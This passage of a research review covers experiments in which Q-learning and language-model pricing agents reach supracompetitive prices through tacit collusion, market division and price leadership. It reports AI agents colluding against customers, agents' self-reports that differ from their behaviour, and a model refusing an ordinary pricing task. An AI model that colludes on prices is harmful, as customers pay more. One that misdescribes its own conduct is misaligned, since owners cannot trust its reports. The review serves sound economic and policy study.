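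If incomplete exploration fully explained the high prices, more exploration should lower them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites an experiment in which enough exploration eliminated collusion. But Calvano and colleagues found that profits tended to be highest with extensive exploration and a low learning rate, and that algorithms that had explored more were more likely to be responding optimally to each other. These findings may be compatible, because exploration in the Calvano experiment always fades, whereas an algorithm that kept charging random prices would keep disrupting any coordination with its rival.

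According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes traced the high prices to the fact that Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price just charged. Suppose the umbrella shop could also work out, every week, what it would have earned at each of the other prices. While its rival charged $14, the shop would repeatedly see that $12 would have earned more, and it would soon cut its price. Learning this way restores competition, but the shop needs a good model of demand to do it.

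Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, reply that those algorithms explored differently from their own. An algorithm can explore mechanically if it starts with very high estimates of what every price will earn. Each price it tries then earns less than estimated, so it lowers that estimate and moves on to the next price, until one price's estimate stays above the rest. Calvano and colleagues argue that algorithms that explore at random learn genuine collusion, even if they update only one estimate at a time.

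The reply is persuasive but incomplete. Asker and colleagues' algorithms had no memory of past prices, so punishment cannot have kept their prices high. But these results do not explain why the algorithms in the 2020 experiment started a price war after one was forced to cut its price, or why those algorithms lost most of their extra profit when their memory was removed. Researchers are now scrutinizing the retaliation itself, in work such as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026).

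### Traders who learn caution

The umbrella shops can at least see each other's prices. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, tests Q-learners on the problem that Green and Porter analysed, in which a low market price may result from cheating or weak demand. Given enough time, the Q-learners still learned to collude, and they started price wars in response to either one.

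Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that the amount of noise (random orders from other investors) can change why profits are high. In their simulated financial market, two Q-learning traders know what an asset is worth and decide how much of it to buy or sell. A large order moves the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves both traders less profit on each unit. Placing a large order is therefore like cutting a price, and holding back is like charging a high one. Neither trader sees the other's orders, but each sees the last market price, which also reflects the noise.

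When those random orders were small, the profit index was about 0.75, but the traders earned only about 10% more than under competition because even a perfect cartel of two gains little in this market. Dou and colleagues then disturbed the price. The traders ignored a small disturbance, but after a larger one both traded aggressively for about two periods before holding back again. When the researchers hid the last price from the traders, the index fell to zero. The traders were colluding tacitly, using the market price to detect possible cheating.

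When the random orders were large, profits were just as high, but the traders no longer punished each other. When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to place an unusually large order, its rival did not react, even though the order had cost the rival money.

The cause was a bias in how the algorithms learn. Suppose a trader places a large buy order just as other investors happen to be buying. The price jumps, the trader loses heavily, and it lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders so far that it stops placing them. If the other investors happen to be selling, the trader makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high, but it then repeats the order and soon corrects the mistake. So only the pessimistic errors last, and they are mainly about large orders, which random price movements affect most. Both traders therefore end up too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this route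 "artificial stupidity" and the punishment route "artificial intelligence".

They count both mechanisms as collusion, but only punishment qualifies under the stricter definition. More noise weakens the punishment mechanism but strengthens the bias. A lower discount factor reduces profits under punishment and hardly affects them under the bias. Hiding past prices would not help with traders who have already learned to ignore them. A better algorithm might, since a trader that overcame its bias could earn more by placing larger orders. Each trader's average profit was about 54 in both settings, so the people on the other side of the trades lose in either case.

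Training took 20 million to 50 billion periods, even longer than in the retail experiments. At one period per second, that is between eight months and about 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before trading with real money.

### Agents that arrive already trained

Developers train a language model before it sees the market. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, the model adapts only by reading the price history and its own notes, rather than by filling in a table of prices. It has presumably read about price wars, so it could match a rival's price cut in the second period. The objection that learning takes decades is therefore weak for language models.

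The Q-learning results are also weak evidence that a language model would collude. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms punished price cuts because doing so had been profitable over hundreds of thousands of periods in one market. A language model in a 300-period run lacks that experience, so its response to a price cut must come from its earlier training and its prompt.

Den Boer and colleagues' point about synchronisation also seems to apply less to language models. Two firms would have to deliberately choose the same Q-learning algorithm and settings, but they can end up with the same language model just by subscribing to a popular one. Their instructions and data may still differ.

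An agent could still arrive at high prices by accident. If it tries a low price in a bad week, it might write itself a note never to do so again and follow that note for the rest of the run. But a language model can also estimate what it would have earned at a price it did not charge, which is the calculation that made Q-learners compete. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the model infers demand from a table of past sales.

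The tests used on Q-learning algorithms apply to other pricing agents more readily than the findings do. A researcher can force a price cut, withhold the price history or shorten the horizon for any kind of agent. With Q-learning, Calvano and colleagues could also read from the table what each algorithm would do in all 225 situations. A language model has no such table, so the researcher has to put it in each situation several times and record the price it sets.

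## Language models setting prices against copies of themselves

In the best-known experiment with language models, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the standard two-firm market. Both firms received the same instruction, which was tested in two wordings. Prices ended above the competitive level under both wordings, but were much higher under one than the other. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with other models, and their results range from near-monopoly prices to ordinary competition.

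### Two endings to one instruction

Fish and colleagues first tested five models in a market with no rival, reasoning that a model that can't find the best price alone isn't fit to compete. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to do the task in two of its three runs, ending both by the sixth period. In one refusal, it wrote that its advice could help manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

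GPT-4's success depended on its notes, a file of plans and a file of insights. In further tests without a rival, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept both files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them every period.

In the two-firm market, both versions of the instruction tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The profit wording, which Fish and colleagues label P1, adds the warning against undermining profitability. The undercutting wording, P2, adds the reminder that a lower price sells more, and permits "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data.

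The researchers ran each version 21 times for 300 periods. Under the undercutting wording, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, just under halfway from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.93. The average profit works out to 0.55 on the profit index. Under the profit wording, prices were substantially higher and the firms' total profit came close to the monopoly level. Some of those runs ended above the monopoly price, which reduces total profit, so at least part of the increase looks like a mistake.

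Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents 20 times under each wording whether lower prices sell more, and every answer was yes. So the undercutting wording does not work by teaching the agent this fact, and seems instead to change what the agent attends to.

Wording mattered even more in the auction experiments than in the shop experiments. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. Agents reminded in their instructions that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below that value and earned an average profit of 11.5% of it, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

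An instruction to care less about the future had almost no effect on prices. Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting wording so that the agent should always prefer earlier profit to later profit, and in 12 runs the average price was 1.685 instead of 1.689. This is only weak evidence against the theory of repeated competition, because a firm with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit, and two firms in this market need a factor of only 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price. Oddly, the rewritten instruction made the agents' plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

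### A worry planted in the notes

Each agent writes down its plans, so Fish and colleagues could look for a fear of retaliation and then test whether it affects prices. They split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from runs with the profit wording.

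An agent that wrote about price wars might have set the same price anyway. To test this, the researchers rewound each run to each of its early periods (2 to 13), replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and asked it for a price again. They did this for both agents with three different sentences, which gave 3,024 new prices. On average, these were 0.039 higher than the original prices, or about 4% of the monopoly markup over cost.

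Erasing the insights could itself have changed the price. But when the researchers erased them in the same way and planted sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. The 0.077 difference between the two results must come from the planted text, so what an agent writes in its notes influences its next price.

It is less clear that fear of price wars explains the high prices in the original runs, since fewer than three sentences in a thousand mention one. Fish and colleagues' partial answer is that agents given the profit wording may already have been cautious without saying so. That would explain why the planted worry raised prices by only 0.020 in runs with that wording, compared with 0.058 in runs with the undercutting wording. This is plausible, but a price that is already high also has less room to rise.

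Their other probe looks at how the agents reacted to each other in the runs themselves. For periods 101 to 300, they estimated

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

with a separate constant for each firm in each run. A positive δ means that an agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less. A positive γ means that its own price changes persist.

| | γ (own last price) | δ (rival's last price) |
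|---|---|---|
| Profit wording | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| Undercutting wording | 0.280 | 0.022 |

If a rival cuts its price by 0.20 for one period, the estimate implies that under the profit wording the other agent charges about 0.02 less in the next period and 0.01 less in the one after. Under the undercutting wording, the first response is only about 0.004. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that is stronger where prices are higher. But the responses are small, and experiments would have to force a price cut to test whether they make it unprofitable.

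### The same market with other models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Fish and colleagues collected their main data in the weeks around the end of that year. For the August 2026 version of the paper, they added 21 runs with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. These runs used high reasoning effort and only the profit wording.

Three other groups have tried the design on different models. Garra, who could not afford GPT-4, used DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model, and kept the market, prompts and notes unchanged. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the set-up for Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a version of the profit wording. In their report for the consultancy Keystone, *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues gave the profit wording to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and extended each run from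 300 periods to 3,000.

| Model | Wording | Runs | Where prices ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Profit | 21 | High enough for near-monopoly profits, with some prices above the monopoly level |
| GPT-4 | Undercutting | 21 | 1.69 on average |
| GPT-5.2 | Profit | 21 | 1.79 on average, with a median of 1.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit | 21 | Above competitive in 76% of runs, above monopoly in about 5% |
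| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Undercutting | 21 | Above competitive in 29% of runs, above monopoly in none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Profit | 5 | Around the monopoly price |
| o3-mini | Profit | 8 | Competitive after 500 to 700 periods |
| GPT-4o | Profit | 8 | Competitive, but later, and some runs never settled there |

GPT-5.2's average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and its average profit was 43% of the way, though Fish and colleagues describe both as about halfway. In the median run, the price was lower and the profit was higher, at 60% of the way. A few runs with very high prices probably explain the gap between the averages and the median. GPT-5.2 therefore prices well above the competitive level, but part of what its customers overpay does not reach the firms.

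With DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect of wording replicated more clearly than near-monopoly pricing did. Under the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level, so the agents were undercutting more than was in their own interest. Garra also repeated the estimate of how agents react to each other, and the pattern reversed. The response to the rival's last price was 0.077 under the profit wording and 0.165 under the undercutting wording, so the agents with higher prices reacted less to their rivals. Most of these agents had settled on a price early, which makes the estimate hard to interpret, but it is still evidence against the idea that steeper retaliation explains the price difference between the two wordings.

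Bagaria and colleagues report the clearest contrary result, which deserves weight even though they call their experiment small. With no rival, o3-mini found the monopoly price every time, within 50 periods, but it competed when it had a rival. The GPT-4o result is hard to use because, with no rival, that model found the monopoly price only a third of the time, too rarely to qualify for the two-firm test by the standard that Fish and colleagues set.

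The length of the runs may explain much of the disagreement. The o3-mini agents took 500 to 700 periods to reach the competitive price, so an experiment that stopped at 300 would have ended too early to see it. High prices might therefore be a temporary phase while agents learn. That phase would last three or four weeks for a shop that reprices hourly and 16 to 23 months for one that reprices daily. A 3,000-period run with GPT-5.2 would help show whether its high prices are also temporary.

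Results from later models don't support Bagaria and colleagues' suggestion that smarter models adjust to the competitive price faster and so are less likely to keep prices high. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than o3-mini and still charged high prices, at least for 300 periods. In a market with a simpler demand rule, Keppo and colleagues found that pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents raised prices 57% above the competitive level, more than pairs of the older DeepSeek-R1 did.

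### What the agent can see

Bichler and colleagues kept the same model and changed how it receives information. They started from the version in which Gemini 3 Flash charged around the monopoly price, altered one feature at a time, and ran each variant five times. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

Neither restricting the agent to 21 fixed prices nor asking it for probabilities over those prices had much effect. Shortening the price history did not lower prices. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, as did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary of how each price had performed. The index fell to 0.13 in the variant that combined both changes, asked for probabilities, and had the agent decide only every 50 periods. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

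The agents' notes suggest a reason. When agents saw the full history, including the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, with remarks about avoiding price wars or holding a high price for the other firm to follow. When they saw only a summary of their own results, the share was 3–6%. An agent that can't see its rival's price also faces the monitoring problem that Green and Porter analysed.

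The original set-up produced high prices even in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer. Customers kept 15% of the total surplus shared between them and the firms. With summaries, hidden prices and infrequent decisions, they kept 95%. Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices. In a single run with four agents of the original kind, from period 74 onwards all four charged the highest price customers would accept and split the profit equally. In a single run with three, the price kept collapsing and recovering.

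A real shop would usually let its agent see rivals' prices, because they are on the rivals' websites and ignoring them seems foolish. It might still have the agent make decisions infrequently, since each call to a model costs money. Fish and colleagues' set-up is therefore a reasonable guess at how a firm would use an agent, but only one of several that an owner with no interest in collusion might pick.

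### Dividing products and holding back output

Firms can also collude by leaving parts of a market to each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a Cournot market with two firms and two products, where each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main version, one firm makes product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. The agents play 50 rounds without knowing how many there will be.

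Under competition, each firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn 1,444 per round. If each firm made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each would earn 1,800. A firm that broke this arrangement by adding 20 units of the other product could earn an extra 200 in that round. The condition for two patient firms implies that they can sustain this division of the market at any discount factor above 0.36, if a breach returns both to competition permanently.

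In an example run with GPT-4.1, each agent completely abandoned one product and never returned to it. Consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, fell to 73% of its competitive level. A perfect cartel would have reduced it to 67%. Lin and colleagues tried six models, each against a copy of itself. Many divided the market, but only a few also held back enough output to harm customers. For the others, dividing the market may have been efficient, since each firm could make what it makes cheaply. Cost savings can't explain every case, though, because GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

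The instruction came close to suggesting that agents divide the products between them, because it told them that making very little of a product, "or even none", may be justified if that yields more profit. Other parts of it pushed the opposite way. It described maximising each round's profit as a route to long-run profit, and it strongly encouraged trial changes of 15 to 20 units, about the size of the most profitable breach. Some agents wrote in their notes that the rival might return to a product or retaliate. In another run, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that it could profitably re-enter a product it had left, so the division was not always stable.

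Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had GPT-4 choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. GPT-4 settled on competitive decisions in all three runs against a program that always produced the competitive quantity, and in all three against one that always chose the most profitable response to the previous period. When they paired it with a copy of itself, output fell, in some cases to half the competitive level. Average prices across nine runs ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level.

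A later experiment simulated a market of five unequal firms, all using GPT-4. In three runs, average prices were 12–32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest, with a 5% market share, produced more than its competitive quantity and earned over twice its competitive profit. A firm that small can sell more at the high price without lowering it much.

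Deshpande and Jacobson argue that these agents restricted output deliberately. The agents invested almost optimally, which suggests competence. And if both firms in the two-firm market had switched to their most profitable replies, they would have reached the competitive outcome in about three steps. This argument is weaker than it looks, because full investment was nearly always the best choice whatever the rivals did, so an agent could discover it without understanding them. Learning the right quantity is harder when the rival is also changing its quantity, and GPT-4 could fail at that even though it succeeded against a predictable program. That success does show that GPT-4 has no fixed habit of producing too little.

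### Instructions that a model improves

People wrote the agents' instructions in all these experiments, but firms increasingly let a model revise an agent's prompt based on results. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested how this affects collusion. Two GPT-5.2 agents competed for 30 periods in each of four markets. Another model then read the records and rewrote a page of general advice that both agents shared. Tian repeated this three times and barred the rewriting model from naming specific prices or setting up a secret channel between the agents.

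The advice became detailed instructions for agents to consider their price relative to the rival's, raise it when rivals' prices drifted up, avoid exact ties, and retreat quickly after bad results. Prices became steadier, and each firm's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly, a change that was statistically significant by the third rewrite. The firms' total profit did not rise significantly. The steadier pattern also appeared in four markets the rewriting model had not seen.

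The agents were already charging supracompetitive prices before the first rewrite, so the rewrites mainly affected stability and how evenly the agents shared the profit. Some of the advice is ordinary competition, since the final version recommends pricing below the market leader, which two firms can't both do. The design also makes coordination easier than it would normally be for rival firms, because the rewriting model aims to increase their combined profit, learns from both firms' records and gives both the same advice. A software vendor with two competing clients might be in that position, much like the shared adviser in Cao and Hu's theory. But an owner tuning an agent alone would see only its own firm's records and would gain from advice on how to undercut the other firm.

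### How far wording and model decide the price

Changing the prompt's wording can matter about as much as changing the model. In seven DeepSeek-V3.1 runs with each wording, at a unit cost of $1, Garra found an average price of $1.73 under the profit wording and $1.40 under the undercutting wording. That gap is almost three-quarters of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. Under the profit wording, prices for the models in the table range from the competitive level to the monopoly level, though the o3-mini runs also lasted ten times as long.

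The effect of the prompt's wording also depended on the model. GPT-4's average price was above the competitive level under both wordings, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was above it only under the profit wording. The language of the prompt may matter too. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) reports prices above the competitive level in a two-firm market without any instruction to collude, and finds that outcomes differed between English and Portuguese. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, a plain request not to collude lowered the price set by a pair of patient GPT-5-mini agents from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it.

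Language models from several developers therefore often set high prices when given an ordinary profit instruction, but they do not do so every time they compete. The profit wording is probably closer to what most owners would write, since few would think to remind an agent that undercutting wins sales. But it also warns against unprofitable actions, and the main experiment by Fish and colleagues did not include the clearest test of default behavior, which would give agents only the shared text about long-run profit, with neither ending.

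Asking a model does not tell its owner whether it will collude. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude with others if it helped set prices. It answered that it would not, and that coordinating prices with competitors is illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions.

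## Markets that mix different models and set-ups

In nearly all the experiments with language models so far, an agent competed against a copy of itself. Two real shops might buy agents from different vendors and give them different instructions and data. Different agents may find it harder to settle on the same high price. But an agent that tends to charge a lot could also lead a rival to raise its price when it would otherwise have competed.

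### Patience and data

Keppo and colleagues varied one difference at a time. Their theory uses a simpler demand rule, but their experiments use the standard market with a unit cost of $1. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that a firm can run on its own computers. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one, which should consider only current-period profit. They made data access unequal by letting one agent see both firms' past prices and the other only its own. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Each row of the table covers ten runs.

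| Agents in the market | Final price | Rise that Keppo and colleagues report | Rise over the competitive price for that number of firms | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 10% | 0.49 |
| Unequal data | $1.58 | 7% | 7% | 0.36 |
| Large and small model | $1.78 | 21% | 21% | 0.87 |
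| Patient agent and fixed Q-learner* | $1.51 | 2% | 2% | 0.12 |
| Patient agent and learning Q-learner* | $1.58 | 8% | 8% | 0.38 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| Five patient* | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

The last two columns are calculated from the demand formula, and the profit index assumes that every firm charged the price shown. In the rows with an asterisk, prices never converged and the price shown is the lowest in the final period, so the index is probably too low.

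The instruction about patience clearly had an effect. Fish and colleagues found almost no effect when they told agents to prefer earlier profit, but a discount factor of zero is much more drastic.

With one patient and one short-sighted agent, a 10% price rise would give the firms about half of the monopoly gain. It is also more than the theory of repeated competition allows, since the threat of a price war can't deter a seller that ignores the future. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. The short-sighted agent would have earned the most in that period by charging $1.55, so some of the remaining markup looks like a pricing error.

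The unequal-data runs fit the theory of monitoring better. In one run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices chose $1.60 and stayed there. The other agent tried $1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at $1.55, where it took some of its rival's customers.

A difference in model size barely affected the price. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter one, they took 458 periods to converge instead of 195, but their final price was almost as high as with two copies of the larger model.

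Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests of patience and data with GPT-5-mini, in five runs each, and concluded that the pattern held. With this model, differences between the agents lowered prices but brought the firms closer to what a successful cartel would earn. Two patient agents charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive level and well above the monopoly price of $1.93. At that price, firms collect only about 14% of the monopoly gain. With one short-sighted agent, the average price was $2.00, or 36% above the competitive level, at which firms collect about 96% of the gain. With unequal data, it was $2.09, or 42% above, at which they collect about 83%.

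### More sellers

The price rises of 36%, 11% and 3% that Keppo and colleagues report for three, four and five agents are too low. The researchers compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two firms, but the competitive price falls as more firms enter. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) gives $1.37 for three firms, and the demand formula gives $1.31 for five. Measured against the competitive price for each number of firms, the rises are 46%, 23% and 15%.

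The three agents charged $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three firms, though the match may be partly luck because $2.00 is a round number. With four agents, prices took 542 periods to converge, and with five they never converged. Adding sellers made high prices harder to reach, but four agents still collected more than half of the monopoly gain.

Lee and Park tested nine models against copies of themselves in two-firm markets, and eight of the nine in three-firm markets. Adding a third firm cut the profit index from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5. Most of the smaller open models scored below zero in both markets. The three-firm figures come from only six runs per model, and the Sonnet runs varied widely.

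Other details of the set-up can outweigh an extra competitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.19 with three firms in Lee and Park's experiment, but 0.79 with four firms in Lee's. The four-firm agents saw a table of the last 20 periods, while the three-firm agents saw only the latest prices and their own cumulative profit. The index also covers only the final 50 periods of the four-firm experiment, but the whole run of the three-firm one. Either difference could affect the score, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how the number of firms matters.

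### Four vendors in one market

Lee filled the four-firm market with the cheapest models from four vendors: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All four ran with as little reasoning as their vendors allow and received a shortened version of the profit wording. Lee tested 11 market compositions in 20 runs of 200 periods each and measured the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50.

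| Firms in the market | Average price | Profit index | Average index of the same models in unmixed markets | Settled runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
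| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Firms in the Claude and Gemini markets captured 79% and 72% of the monopoly gain, and those in the DeepSeek markets captured 24%. Firms in the GPT markets captured none of it, even though they were hardly competing. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that many customers left. The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever firm had changed its price last. On average, customers in the GPT markets were worse off than they would have been under a perfect cartel.

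Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in those four runs the price never came down. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement, although each firm was earning less than half of its competitive profit.

The mixed markets had an average index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of models mattered more. Markets that paired Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek were more collusive than the average of the two models' unmixed markets, while those that paired Claude with DeepSeek or GPT were less collusive than that average.

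Lee traces this to the opening periods. Every Claude agent opened at 2.50, and markets with Gemini or Claude in them started above the monopoly price. Both models cut their prices readily for about 30 periods and then almost stopped reacting, so the market price stayed about where it was. Gemini started and stopped at higher prices. In markets with Claude and DeepSeek, the price started lower, and it fell further before settling because DeepSeek answered almost two-thirds of early price cuts with one of its own.

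GPT, by contrast, kept prices moving. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

Firms did worst relative to their own models' records in the market with one model from each vendor. Half of those runs ended near the competitive price, and customers got back 94% of what they would lose under a cartel. Of the seven mixing effects, only this one remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven markets, and only on one of Lee's two tests. The other six are better read as a pattern than individually.

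### Why the price leader earns the least

Gemini did the most to keep prices high, but when it shared a market with either of the other two models that colluded, it earned less than that model did. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula implies that a DeepSeek firm makes 7% less on each unit than a Gemini firm but sells 27% more units, so it earns 0.197 per period while a Gemini firm earns 0.167. The gap is a quarter of what a firm could gain by moving from competition to monopoly.

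Economists call this price leadership. The leader holds the price up and loses customers to followers that charge slightly less.

Gemini could have narrowed the gap by matching its rivals' lower prices. If all four firms had charged 1.79, each would have earned 0.178. But after the first 30 periods, Gemini agents that had been undercut lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek, which usually ended up charging less than its partners. Gemini still earned far more by leading than it would have in a price war, since the competitive profit is only 0.082.

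GPT earned less than every partner for another reason. It followed price changes late, so its price was often higher than its rivals' just after they had cut theirs and lower just after they had raised them.

Lee points out that an investigator who looks for the firm that raised the price will find one that gained relatively little, while the firm that gained most may never have raised its price.

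### One model in two set-ups

Two firms that buy the same model can use it differently. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using Gemini 3 Flash in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller wins all 1,000 customers. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, no customer pays more than 0.36, and firms can choose from 21 evenly spaced prices. Because of the gaps between these prices, competition between two firms can settle at a price from 0.10 to 0.126.

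The first is the one from Fish and colleagues, in which the agent sees the raw price history and names one price each period. In the second, the agent decides only every 25 periods. It reads a summary of how each price has performed for its own firm and assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices. A program then draws the firm's price from that distribution every period.

When an agent faced a copy of itself, only the first set-up kept prices high. To see why prices under the second drifted down to the competitive range, suppose two agents using it both spread their prices between 0.20 and 0.30. A firm that draws 0.30 usually sells nothing, because its rival has probably drawn a lower price, while a firm that draws 0.20 nearly always sells. Both agents' summaries therefore make 0.20 look better, and both shift probability towards it. Once 0.20 is the highest price in use, it too starts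 losing sales to lower prices. Neither agent can see that the other is doing the same, so neither has much reason to hold a high price and wait for its rival to follow.

Bichler and colleagues imitated the second kind of agent with a short formula. It keeps most of the previous distribution, favours recently profitable prices, penalises prices above the one it has used most, and tries only a few higher prices. In simulations against the same opponents, the formula's final price was closer to the agent's than that of any alternative they tried. The penalty on higher prices was the main cause of the downward drift.

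The outcome differed again when one run paired the two approaches. An agent of the first kind competed with one that issued a new distribution every period and could see its rival's prices. After about 45 periods, both moved their prices to the top of the range. In each of the last 100 periods, the first agent charged 0.36. The second charged the same price in two-thirds of those periods and one step less, 0.347, in the rest. When they tied, each earned 130. When the second agent undercut the first, it won every customer and earned 247, while the first earned nothing. Over those 100 periods, the second agent earned 66% of the total profit, and customers still paid almost the monopoly price.

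When the second agent could not see its rival's price, it could not set its own exactly one step below. But it could tell from its own sales that high prices were working, because the first agent was holding the price up. Prices moved in cycles, averaging about 0.26, and the second agent took 71% of the profit. Hiding rivals' prices therefore protects customers less when another firm leads price increases.

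Which agent earns more can also change. In another pairing, the second agent read a summary but named a single price. It took 86% of the profit when it could see its rival's price and 25% when it could not. Three-firm markets that combined agents of the first kind with agents that issued distributions ended at or near the competitive price. Each of these results comes from a single run, so they show that these outcomes are possible but give little evidence of how often they occur.

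### Rivals that use other software

Some competitors will use pricing software with no language model in it. Bichler and colleagues ran a tournament of seven standard learning algorithms in the same winner-takes-all market. Each algorithm played every other algorithm and a copy of itself, for a total of 28 pairings, and each pairing had ten runs of 10 million periods. Prices ended in the competitive range in 25 of the 28 pairings.

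The clearest exception was a pair of UCB algorithms, which stayed near the highest possible price. UCB gives extra weight to prices it has seldom tried. The other two exceptions were mixed pairs that included PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method.

The tournament shows the algorithms' long-run behavior, which a real shop might never reach. Pairs that learned only from the prices they had charged took a median of 600,000 periods to become competitive, or 68 years of hourly pricing. Pairs that also worked out what every other price would have earned took fewer than 10,000. A language model can profit from slow learners before they become competitive. Over 2,000 periods, the agent that issued a new distribution every 25 periods took 71–72% of the profit against each of four standard algorithms, mostly by undercutting them.

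Keppo and colleagues paired their patient language model with a Q-learner that had first trained against another Q-learner. The price ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it if learning continued. They conclude that mixing types of algorithm prevents coordination, because a Q-learner cannot recognize a steady high price as a signal to coordinate.

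The evidence for that explanation is weak. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also lost most of their extra profit when they met unfamiliar Q-learners, so any new partner may cause the problem. The failure to converge mainly shows that the Q-learner's price kept jumping. The 8% rise is slightly larger than the one in the unequal-data market, where prices did converge.

Much also depends on which algorithm the language model competes against. Bichler and colleagues matched a language model with a simple program that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a period with no sale. The language model copied the program's price from the third period onwards. Since a tie counts as a sale, the program kept raising its price, and both reached the monopoly price by period 21 and stayed there. Another opponent calculated what every price would have earned. It stayed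 just below the language model's price and took 71% of the profit. The language model stopped charging a high price after about 200 periods.

### Does variety break collusion?

Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile when agents differ, while Lee finds that differences alone do not reduce it. Their experiments have little in common, however. Keppo and colleagues mostly gave two firms the same model but made them differ in patience or data. Lee gave four firms the same instruction and data but models from different vendors. Ignoring the future gives an agent a reason to cut its price, whereas simply using another vendor's model does not. Keppo and colleagues also measure how far prices rise and whether they converge, while Lee measures the share of the monopoly gain that firms collect.

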